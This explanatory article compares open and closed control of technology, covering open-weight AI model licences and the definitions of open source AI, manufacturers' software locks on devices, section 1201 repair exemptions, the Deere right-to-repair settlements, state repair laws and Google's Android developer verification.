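# Open and closed control of advanced technology, and whether closed ecosystems concentrate power

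## What "open" and "closed" mean for devices, programs and AI models

"Open" and "closed" describe how far the maker of a technology lets other people inspect, change, run and build on it. People apply the terms to phones, tractors, operating systems and AI models, and the disputes share a worry about concentration of power, which means that fewer people or organizations can decide matters for many others without their consent. Most of the makers that raise this worry own platforms. A platform is a product on which other people run or sell their own products, such as an operating system, an app store or an AI model that a company offers over the internet. A platform and its add-ons and services form a closed ecosystem if the owner decides what anyone may install, connect, repair or change.

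Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, illustrates the difference between open and closed access. Moonshot made the model available to download in July 2026. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Moonshot also runs the model on its own machines and charges customers $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send and $15 per million they receive.

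A hospital that wants Kimi K3 to summarise referral letters for its doctors can use the model in two ways, which may produce identical summaries. It can send each letter to Moonshot through an API, an interface that lets one program pass requests to another, and pay by the token. Or it can copy the package onto its own server, so that the letters never leave the building.

If the hospital uses the service, though, Moonshot sets the price and usage limits and decides how long the model stays available. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in mid-2026, and every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. A hospital with its own copy can run it for as long as its machines last, but it must supply the compute, the chips and machine time that a model needs. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent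 Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor that Moonshot released in the autumn. It puts the model's files at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which all but rules out a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

### Four questions in one word

When people ask whether a product is open, they may be asking any of these:

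- Who may look inside it and learn how it works?
- Who may change it?
- Who may run it, or connect their own products to it?
- Who decides its future, meaning what the next version contains, when support ends and what the terms will be?

If the hospital has its own copy of Kimi K3, it may run and alter the model. It can inspect the model only in part, because the package listed in Moonshot AI's licence includes the model, its code and its documentation, with no mention of the text the model learned from. Moonshot alone decides what the next Kimi will be. If the hospital uses the service instead, Moonshot controls how the model is run, altered and inspected, as well as what comes next. A customer who dislikes that can leave, unless leaving costs more than staying on worse terms, which economists call lock-in.

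### Source code, licences and two definitions

The terms "open" and "closed" come from software. Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read. Another program usually translates it into machine instructions, which a computer can run but people have no practical way to read or alter. A company that sells only the translated version is therefore the only one that can readily inspect or change the program. Copyright adds a legal restriction, since copying or adapting a program generally requires a licence, meaning permission on stated terms.

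In *The GNU Project*, Richard Stallman recalls that someone refused to give him and MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab the source code for the program that controlled their printer. The program lacked features the lab badly wanted. In January 1984 Stallman quit his job to write GNU, a complete operating system that people could share and change, and in 1985 he and friends founded the Free Software Foundation.

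The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. "Free" refers to liberty, so a free program may cost money. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, which the foundation defines as the form that a developer prefers for making changes. Applying this idea of a "preferred form" to AI models later caused most of the difficulty in defining open AI.

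Stallman also saw that a program released as open could later be closed. MIT released the X Window System, a graphics program, under a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. Computer makers built X into their own systems and distributed it only as machine code, under nondisclosure agreements, so most users got a version they could neither study nor share. Stallman's remedy was copyleft, a licence rule that requires anyone who distributes the program to pass on the same freedoms.

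The label "open source" dates from a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced that it would release its code. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), the participants wanted a name that stressed the business case for sharing code and avoided the political tone of "free software". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten criteria. Among them, the program must come with source code, and the licence must allow changes and resale and may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour. A licence that excludes businesses or genetic research therefore fails. The Free Software Foundation dislikes the open source philosophy but accepts that nearly all open source programs are also free software. At their core, both camps require terms that let anyone use, study, change and share a thing,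 along with whatever they need to do so.

Neither definition gives users a say in a program's future. The Free Software Foundation says in a revision note that the freedom to distribute your own modified version carries no right to take part in someone else's project. Anyone unhappy with the maintainers can instead copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. How useful this is depends on whether somebody has the skill, money and users to maintain a fork.

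### What an AI model consists of

A language model has four main parts. The architecture is the design for how the numbers inside the model combine to turn an input into an output. The training data are the texts, images or other examples the model learns from. The training code repeatedly runs those examples through the architecture, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. The weights, often called parameters, are the resulting numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model using a fairly short program called inference code.

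An AI model is one part of a larger system. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) counts the user interface, the standing instructions to the model, the usage logs and the chips as other parts. The paper drew on a meeting of more than 40 specialists convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. The distinction between model and system matters for safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses such requests. Others, such as filters and monitoring, are in the surrounding system, and a person who downloads the weights can run the model without installing them.

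Weights are a poor match for source code because no programmer wrote them and reading them explains very little. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, compares a weights file to a stream of data with commas in it and sees nothing there that copyright would cover. If he is right, it is uncertain whether licences that rely on copyright can be enforced for weights. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework meant for models.

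Weights are just as unlike a finished program in machine form, which its buyer can hardly change. Someone who holds a model's weights can change much of what it does through fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. AI Central reports that this takes hours on one high-end graphics chip with methods that adjust only a small share of the weights. But if the training data contained something fraudulent, or something whose owner has since withdrawn consent, Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove it from the weights short of retraining the whole model. So the hospital can teach Kimi K3 its own abbreviations, but it cannot find out which medical texts the model was trained on or remove the bad ones.

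### Degrees of release

A developer can share some of these parts and keep others private. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges the options in six levels, using systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
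| Hosted | Simple input and output on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

People now distinguish fewer levels in the middle of this scale. They call a model "hosted" if it stays on a provider's machines and can be used only through an app or an API. They call it "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code.

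Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, since a developer can offer any kind of access to everyone or only to people it has vetted. Gating works fairly well on hosted systems, where the developer can revoke an account, but badly for downloads, because one approved person can pass the file to anyone. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Structured access is a deliberate middle course in which the developer keeps the weights but gives selected outsiders defined kinds of access, for example for safety research.

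Releasing a model more openly makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman describes this as a tension between sharing power and limiting harm. How much harm to count is disputed. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue for considering both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the harm that open release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

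The levels describe releases better than companies, because a model can change levels and a company can have models at several levels at once. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* lists three Meta models: a small one, Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence; a larger one, Muse Spark Open, with weights available on Meta's own terms; and the most advanced, Muse Wonder, which Meta keeps to itself. Muse Wonder is Meta's attempt at a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for generally holding back the company's best technology. In Solaiman's sample,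 language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly more open, and more powerful ones were mostly more closed. Size no longer separates the two groups, since the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

A single scale also has a weakness, because a developer might publish data and code but little about testing, or only the weights. Basdevant and colleagues prefer to describe each component separately, along with its licence and documentation. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* defends that approach because it stops people treating "open" as a yes-or-no property. The component view is more useful for questions about power because it shows which part someone has held back. The scale is still useful for saying roughly how open a release is.

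### The 2024 definition and the dispute over training data

These labels have consequences, and someone has to decide who may use them. For instance, the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its documentation requirements. Researchers use the term "open-washing" for the practice of advertising openness while withholding what outsiders would need to check or reuse a system.

The Open Source Initiative set out to fix a meaning. Its difficulty was the preferred form: for a program that is the source code, but in the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to frequently asked questions* (2024) the organisation conceded that nobody had a clear answer for AI. Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition appeared on 28 October 2024. In it the Open Source Initiative demands the familiar freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and three things to make them real:

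- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code that the developer used to train and run the system, down to the filtering of the data
- "data information", detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"

Data information means a full description of all the training data, including data the developer cannot share, plus a list of the data that is publicly available and the data that third parties sell or supply. It does not include the dataset itself. Weights alone never qualify, however permissive the licence.

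Smith and colleagues describe the two sides of the dispute that followed. Some people hold that data serves as source code in AI, because the weights encode its statistical properties. Others point to privacy, consent and licensing, which can make full release unlawful or wrong. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025) collect the objections. The Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its training data, such as personal medical records, had to stay private, but it accepts that using the application could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether publicly available training sets were the only way to respect users' rights, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Others complained that the definition is too strict. Developers have made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without the training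 code, and none of the top commercial releases met the definition.

Much of this depends on what "modify" means. The weights are the preferred form for changing a model's writing style, as the Llama variants show. But they are nearly useless for rebuilding a model with a different mix of languages or without a disputed source, which requires the training data. A description of the data is only a partial substitute, because two teams working from it would gather somewhat different texts. It helps an auditor even less, because nobody can search a description for a particular sentence or a particular patient. The 2024 compromise therefore sacrifices more of the ability to inspect a model than of the ability to change it.

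James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), wants a stricter standard for openness. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" and points to the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases by which parts they include. The institute would still accept a thoroughly documented, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released with its weights and training methods but no data, falls into the framework's third class, "Open Model".

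### Three hard cases

Some developers publish weights under their own licences. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it required services with more than 700 million users to pay for a licence and barred people from using Llama to train other models, as The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) reported. That ban covers distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, defended the limits as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the cost to Meta's business.

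Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 follow the same pattern with a much lower threshold. Anyone may use, modify and sell the model. But a company that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt. The licence fails the Open Source Definition because it singles out one line of business, though Willison credits Moonshot with saying "open weight" and never "open source". According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, Meta set the same $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open, while DeepSeek lets anyone host its models without a revenue ceiling.

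These conditions don't affect the hospital with its own server, but they matter to everyone who needs someone else to host the model, because the licence lets Moonshot choose which large companies may do it. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot has given up control over who can inspect and change the weights, but has kept much of its control over who may run the model for others.

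The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most used open models in a 2026 Mozilla survey carried a licence the Initiative approves, but that this does not make them open source AI. A weights file released on its own under Apache 2.0 comes with every permission but none of the data or training code.

OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is at the other end. The institute releases the weights with the training data, the training code and the evaluation methods. That appears to satisfy both the 2024 definition and the critics who want the data itself. There is no official ruling, because the Open Source Initiative doesn't certify models, as Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* points out, and existing lists of compliant models are other people's assessments. A researcher who doubts one of OLMo's answers can search the training text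 for its origin, or remove some of that text, retrain the model and compare the results. Anyone may lawfully develop OLMo in a different direction, but only those with enough chips can retrain it.

Google publishes the core code of Android, and anyone may copy and change it. But Google's app store is proprietary, as are the background services that many apps rely on for notifications, location and payments, and phone makers obtain them under contract with Google. The Free Software Foundation says that if program A automatically launches program B to handle some cases, anyone who distributes A unchanged must consider whether both are free. By that test, a typical phone sold with Google's apps and services is not open, even though Android's core code is. A manufacturer can build a phone on the public code alone, but many familiar apps will not work properly or will not start.

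Some phones and other devices run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Even if the owner can read, change and compile the source code, the device will not run the result. The Free Software Foundation calls this practice tivoization and regards the freedom to change such software as an "empty pretense". Breaking this digital lock may also be illegal, because many countries have anti-circumvention laws that forbid people to break such locks on copyrighted material, including the software in devices they own.

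## How manufacturers keep control of devices after selling them

A person who buys a tractor or a phone owns the hardware but usually gets only a licence to use the software inside it. *Repair, Modification, or Resale of Software-Enabled Consumer Electronic Devices* (Yeh, 2016), a report for the US Congress, explains that such a licence can restrict resale, alterations and repairs. Few owners read the licence, and it would be impractical for a manufacturer to sue everyone who breaks it. Technical locks enforce the restrictions without a lawsuit, and anti-circumvention law restricts bypassing the locks.

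### Locks in the machine

Manufacturers lock start-up software with digital signatures. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the private key, and builds a matching public key into the device's main chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite. Before releasing a version of the operating system, the manufacturer uses a formula to reduce the file to a short fingerprint, then uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

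When the owner presses the power button, the chip runs a small program from its permanent memory. That program checks the signature on the next piece of software, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the operating system the same way. If someone has changed even one character of the system, the signature no longer matches and the start-up stops.

A chip that blocks altered operating systems protects a phone's owner, since a thief or spy who briefly has the phone cannot install one. But the chip also blocks owners who want different software, so the manufacturer has to decide whether to give them a way around it. On most of Google's Pixel phones, the owner can unlock the bootloader, which erases the phone's data, and then install another system. Apple offers no such option on the iPhone.

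A manufacturer can also tie a part to one particular device, which repairers call parts pairing. The part carries a chip with a serial number, and the device's main computer stores the original part's number. If the part is replaced, the numbers no longer match, and the device may show a warning, switch off some functions or stop working until someone enters the new number with the manufacturer's software. For years, an iPhone with a replacement screen or battery from an independent shop displayed a message about an unknown part and lost some features, even if the part came from another iPhone. Apple has since made it easier to reuse its own parts. Manufacturers say pairing protects against theft and against tampering with fingerprint and face sensors. That argument is strong for a sensor that unlocks a bank account and much weaker for a battery. It does not apply to the coffee makers and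 printers that Yeh described, whose manufacturers used similar checks to block cheaper pods and toner.

Tractors and cars contain many small computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine, the brakes and other systems. When a unit detects a fault, it stores a code and may cut the engine's power until someone clears the fault. Clearing codes, calibrating new parts and reprogramming the units all require a program that can communicate with them. If the manufacturer gives that program only to its dealers, an owner with the right part and skills may still need a dealer to complete the repair.

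Some companies use remote attestation to check from a distance whether a phone is running approved software. A bank's server, for example, sends the phone a random number. A protected chip in the phone has already recorded whether the bootloader was locked and which operating system it loaded. The chip signs that record together with the random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. If the record shows an unapproved system, the bank can turn the customer away. Many Android apps rely on a Google service, Play Integrity, to make this judgement. An owner who lawfully installs another operating system may therefore lose access to a banking app, even if the new system is just as secure.

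Other functions depend on the manufacturer's servers. In October 2025 Google ended support for its first two generations of Nest thermostats. Owners can still control the heating with the dial on the wall, but no longer from a phone, because phone commands travelled through Google's servers.

A skilled person with physical access to the device may be able to defeat a start-up check or a paired part. Attestation and missing servers are much harder to get round, because the decision happens on a computer the owner never had. In that respect, the thermostat's owner is in the same position as the hospital that rents Kimi K3 through an API.

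### The legal lock: section 1201

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, mainly to stop people from copying digital films, music and programs. Section 1201 of the act is the American anti-circumvention law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) quotes the law's definition of circumvention, which is to decrypt, bypass, remove or disable a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work "without the authority of the copyright owner". The ban applies to the software in a tractor as well as to films.

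Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes breaking a digital lock an offence separate from copying. NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* gives the example of a bootlegger who breaks the lock on a DVD and sells copies of the film, and is liable separately for each act. A farmer who bypasses a lock to fix her own tractor may violate section 1201 without infringing anyone's copyright.

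Congress foresaw some of this and wrote permanent exceptions into the statute, including for security testing and for certain reverse engineering that makes programs work together. It also created what it called a "fail-safe", which requires the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, to decide every three years which classes of works to exempt because the ban is hindering their lawful use or is likely to. Supporters of an exemption bear the burden of proving that the use is probably lawful and that the lock interferes with it or soon will.

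An exemption expires after three years unless somebody asks for it again. An earlier exemption let people with physical disabilities break locks on video games so that they could use other controllers or software. No one petitioned to renew it, and it is missing from the current list (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has used a short renewal procedure, in which a paragraph or two and a sworn declaration are normally enough. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, still has to file for each of its exemptions. Its *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) describes the process as a way to "claw back" rights that the act took away.

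A more serious limit is that the exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock. Other parts of section 1201 forbid making, offering or providing products and services designed for circumvention, and the Librarian has no authority to exempt anyone from those parts. The U.S. Copyright Office repeated this in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round.

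A farmer who can program is allowed to write software that gets past the lock on her tractor and use it for a repair that an exemption covers. If she sells that software to her neighbours or posts it online, she risks breaking the ban on distributing tools, even though each neighbour would be allowed to use it. Very few farmers can write such a program, so most cannot use this permission. Independent repair shops can write or buy tools more easily, but the ban also mentions services, which leaves some doubt about how far a shop may advertise and sell the work.

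The same provisions affect people who share code. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026), the code-sharing site GitHub received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any other year since it began reporting them. GitHub says a few very large takedowns may explain the record, so the record is weak evidence of a general trend.

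### Why repair has done better than modification

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the exemptions now in force. The exemptions for devices vary considerably in what they allow.

| Device | What an owner may break the lock for |
|---|---|
| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Diagnosis, repair or modification |
| Consumer devices in general | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair |
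| Food equipment in shops and restaurants | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair |
| Medical devices | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair |
| Phones and tablets | Running or removing apps; joining another network |
| Smart TVs | Running other apps, but not to get at copyrighted works without permission |
| 3D printers | Using another supplier's material |

The copyright exemptions for device software cover repair in general terms, but except for vehicles, they cover modification only for particular purposes, such as removing an app from a phone. They differ because the use must be lawful under copyright. For device software, that generally means fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on the market for it.

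On 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered those factors for medical devices in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (Law.co, 2026). It upheld the repair exemption, which two manufacturers' associations had challenged. The court accepted that an independent technician uses a scanner's software for a new purpose, to fix a broken machine, while a hospital uses it to examine patients. It also accepted that the software is functional rather than expressive, and that repair does not hurt the market for the original because the technician copies only what the repair requires, keeps no copy and creates no rival product. The manufacturers cited a 2023 Supreme Court ruling on Andy Warhol's use of a photograph to argue that a repairer uses the software for the same purpose its maker intended, but neither the Copyright Office nor the court agreed.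 The judges were deciding whether the Librarian had acted reasonably, and they stressed that this was not an infringement case, so a manufacturer could still try the argument against a particular repair company.

Most of that reasoning supports modification less strongly. Yeh points out that copyright law defines repair as restoring a machine to its original specifications, so anyone can tell in advance what a repaired scanner will do. The effects of a modification are much harder to predict. The owner may be fixing a flaw that the manufacturer ignores or unlocking a feature that the manufacturer sells separately, and unlocking features could well hurt the market for the software. Altering a program can also count as adapting it, which generally requires a licence. The Office has therefore considered each purpose for modifying devices separately.

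The Copyright Office grants even repair exemptions one class of device at a time. In 2024 it allowed owners to break digital locks to repair food equipment in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines, but declined to cover industrial machines, IP Update reported. It also did not adopt a petition that year about AI safety research.

### The proceeding for 2027

The current exemptions run until October 2027, and the round that will replace them is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 renewal petitions, up from 38 in the previous round and 32 in the one before. On 28 October 2026 the Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices.

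That exemption lost its place in the short procedure because its opponents showed "meaningful opposition", which means evidence that the old record no longer supports the rule. The opponents were AdvaMed (one of the two associations that had just lost in court), Philips, and a group of trade bodies for films, music and video games, according to the investment newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). AdvaMed filed sworn statements from executives at device companies and argued that the software for servicing a machine is a separate work from the software for operating it, with its own locks, and that manufacturers license and sell the servicing materials as separate products.

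The associations had also argued in court that the software was mainly for repair and maintenance, but the judges said they had pointed to no evidence of this in the record. Comments on the renewals were due less than four weeks after that ruling, and AdvaMed used its comments to supply some evidence. If the Office accepts the argument, the fair-use analysis would change and the manufacturers' business model would become a reason to keep the lock, because a technician who breaks into servicing software uses it for exactly the purpose its maker sells it for and may take away a sale.

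Gayed quotes Trimedx, an independent company that maintains hospital equipment, on a case in which locks kept it from getting the software keys it needed. According to Trimedx, the remaining options were to pay the manufacturer's inflated price or leave the device out of use.

The decision means supporters must argue for the exemption from scratch, while the present rule stays in force. They must file their full case by 7 December 2026, and opponents must file theirs by 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March, with hearings to follow. Nine other classes of exemption go through the same stages, including a request to break locks on smart TVs to remove software that identifies what people are watching.

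### Deere and its repair software

Since 2015, a legal exemption has allowed American farmers to break the digital locks on their vehicles for repair and modification. The exemption alone did little for owners of John Deere tractors, who continued to depend on Deere & Company's dealers because they lacked the necessary software.

Deere's repair program, Service ADVISOR, comes in two versions, according to a summary of the litigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Dealers had the full version, which can diagnose faults, calibrate parts and reprogram the control units. Farmers and independent mechanics could get Customer Service ADVISOR, which gave only partial diagnostics, could not reprogram the units and left out Deere's database of known problems and solutions. If a combine stopped during harvest with a fault that needed reprogramming, its owner had to wait for a dealer.

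The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 together with a group of states that eventually numbered five. The plaintiffs called Deere the dominant maker of large tractors and combines, but they alleged a monopoly only in the repairs that require the full program. They argued that a farmer who has bought a tractor cannot cheaply switch to another brand when it breaks, so repair of Deere machines is a market of its own. Only Deere, they said, has the information needed to build a tool that performs every repair, and it kept others out of the market for those repairs by giving that tool only to its dealers. As a result, the plaintiffs alleged, farmers paid more and waited longer, while dealers gained other repair work and parts sales. According to the complaint, Deere's internal documents described the restrictions as a way to grow its parts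 business.

Farmers can ask about repairs before they buy and choose another brand, but even those who know about the restrictions may be unable to work out what they will cost over the life of the machine. Judge Iain Johnston made this point in June 2025 when he refused to decide the case in Deere's favour on the written pleadings. The Supreme Court had held in a 1992 case about Kodak photocopiers that such a gap in information can make repair a separate market.

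Deere also argued that it could not monopolize these repairs because its dealers perform them. The judge rejected that too, reasoning that monopoly power is the power to control prices or keep competitors out, and that Deere had it, on the facts alleged, because it decided who could use the tool. On this reasoning, a company can hold a monopoly in a market where it sells nothing if every seller there needs something only that company can supply. The ruling assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and because Deere settled, no trial tested them.

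In one of two settlements, Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to end a class action by farmers and to make digital repair tools widely available. The judge gave preliminary approval on 18 May. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* describes the objections. Legal fees would leave about $79 million for more than 200,000 farmers, or roughly $395 each. Willie Cade, a longtime campaigner for farmers' right to repair, calculated that this is less than the price of one dealer visit for a typical 500-acre farm. He also complained that Deere need only offer the tools on "fair and reasonable" terms, which neither cap the price nor match what dealers pay. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection, mainly because members of the class could not challenge Deere's repair monopoly together "for a generation".

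The settlement with the government followed on 8 July 2026. For ten years Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers. The FTC lists what that includes:

- reading, clearing and resetting fault codes
- reprogramming electronic components, including pairing newly installed parts with the machine
- restarting a machine that has shut down because of an emissions fault
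- searching the technical manuals and Deere's own troubleshooting solutions

Deere must also release any new repair tool to everyone once more than half of its US dealers have it, and tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. It must report on its compliance every 60 days until the first tools are out, then once a year (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers’ right to repair*, 2026). A violation can extend the order's ten-year term. The order becomes binding when the judge signs it.

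Critics of the class settlement liked this one much better. Cade said it gives farmers "real hope", and Nathan Proctor of the consumer group U.S. PIRG noted that Deere would have to hand over materials it had previously withheld. Farmers get no money from it, but they keep their right to sue. It also defines "fair and reasonable" in more detail. According to Paul, Weiss, the tests include what dealers pay for similar items, what other manufacturers charge, and whether farmers and independent repairers can afford the price.

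The order opens tractor repair to competition, but the duties it lists do not include publishing source code. Deere still writes the only complete repair program and may offer it by subscription. A farmer will be able to pair a new controller without calling a dealer, but will do it with Deere's software, at a price that Deere sets and a judge may later review. If the order expires in the mid-2030s and nobody has built a competing tool, Deere could in principle restrict repair again, subject to state law at the time.

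### What state repair laws require

State legislatures have required manufacturers to supply parts, manuals and tools, because a state cannot exempt anyone from section 1201, the federal ban on circumvention. An owner who uses the manufacturer's own tool acts with the manufacturer's authority and so is not circumventing.

The laws differ mainly in which products they cover and for how long.

- **New York** was first with a general electronics law, which covers devices made since July 2023. Late amendments weakened it. Manufacturers need not provide passwords or other means of getting past security locks, and they may sometimes sell a whole assembly in place of the one component that failed.
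- **California** requires parts, tools and documentation for three years after a model's last production date if it sells for $50 to $99.99, and for seven years if it costs $100 or more.
- **Minnesota** covers most electronics sold since July 2021 but leaves out cars, farm machines, medical devices and game consoles.
- **Colorado** has separate laws for powered wheelchairs, farm equipment and consumer electronics. 404 Media singles out the farm law, passed in 2023, as a good one.
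- **Oregon** was the first to restrict parts pairing. For devices made since January 2025, a manufacturer may not use pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, to reduce the device's performance or to show misleading warnings.

Colorado and Washington also limit pairing, under electronics laws that took effect in January 2026, and a Texas repair law followed in September.

Oregon's rule goes furthest because it restricts the locks that stop a device from accepting a replacement part without the manufacturer's approval. Laws that only require manufacturers to sell parts still let them set the prices and decide which parts count as genuine. Under Oregon's rule, a shop can move a working screen from a broken phone to another phone without needing anything from the manufacturer. Apple opposed this part of the bill, arguing that it would force the company to accept parts of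 unknown origin, including in components that protect personal data.

None of these laws gives owners a general right to change the software, so the states treat repair and modification differently, much as the Copyright Office does. The laws also exclude many expensive machines, which fall under other rules. Minnesota's law, for example, doesn't cover hospital scanners, which is one reason the federal exemption for medical devices matters so much to hospitals.

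### Android developer verification

Manufacturers can also add restrictions to devices that people already own. Android phones have long allowed owners to install apps from outside Google's store, which is known as sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android devices, which include nearly all phones sold with Google's apps, would install apps in the normal way only if the developers had registered with Google. The requirement started on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google plans to extend it worldwide from 2027, including to the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to allow rival app stores.

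To register, a developer pays $25 and gives Google a legal name, an address, an email address, a phone number and, in many cases, an official identity document. The developer then lists each app's package name (its unique identifier on Android) and proves control of the key that signs the app. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity document, but their apps can go on no more than 20 devices. Google compares registration to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search, because registration establishes who made an app without reviewing its contents.

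The first version of the plan had no practical way round for ordinary users. After months of protest Google added what it calls the advanced flow, for people who want apps from unregistered developers:

1. The owner switches on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. The owner confirms that nobody is coaching them through the process.
3. The phone restarts and the owner unlocks it again, which ends any phone call or remote-control session.
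4. The owner waits one day, then confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The owner can then install unregistered apps, either for seven days or indefinitely, and sees a warning each time.

Apps installed from a computer by cable, using a developer tool called Android Debug Bridge, are exempt from both registration and the waiting period. This keeps software development practical but does little for someone who owns only a phone.

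Google designed the flow to counter a particular fraud. A caller claims to be from the victim's bank, says that the account is in danger and tells the victim to install a "verification" app. The app reads the codes that the real bank sends, and the criminals use them to steal the victim's money. Ordinary warnings do little to prevent this, because the caller stays on the line and the victim trusts the caller more than the phone. Restarting the phone ends the call, and the one-day wait gives the victim time to calm down or speak to somebody else. Google's separate argument for registration is that criminals whose apps it blocks can return the next day under a new name, and that an identity requirement makes this slower and more expensive.

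F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free and open source apps, warned in September 2025 that the original plan would end the project in its existing form. F-Droid takes published source code, checks it and builds the apps itself. It says it cannot force thousands of independent developers to register with Google. It also says it cannot register their apps in its own name, because it would then take over the apps' identifiers and the exclusive right to distribute them. Some developers have good reasons not to hand over identity papers, for instance because they write tools for dissidents. F-Droid also notes that Android already scans apps from every source for malware, and that malware has repeatedly appeared in Google's own store, where Google had vetted the developers.

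The advanced flow partly solves this problem. F-Droid's existing users can go through it once and keep using F-Droid. New users are harder to attract, because anyone who wants to try an app must first change a setting meant for programmers and wait until the next day. Google also wrote the flow and can lengthen or remove it.

The evidence on malware supports Google's claim that sideloading is riskier more strongly than it supports Google's particular remedy. Google says its analysis found over 50 times more malware from apps sideloaded from the internet than from apps in its store, but it published the figure without the data needed to check it. The best independent study, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021), used security-software records from about 12 million Android devices in 2019. Google's store accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of the unwanted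 ones, a category that includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. An installation from anywhere else was therefore about three times as likely to be unwanted. Direct downloads from the web were rare but considerably riskier than the average for installations from outside the store.

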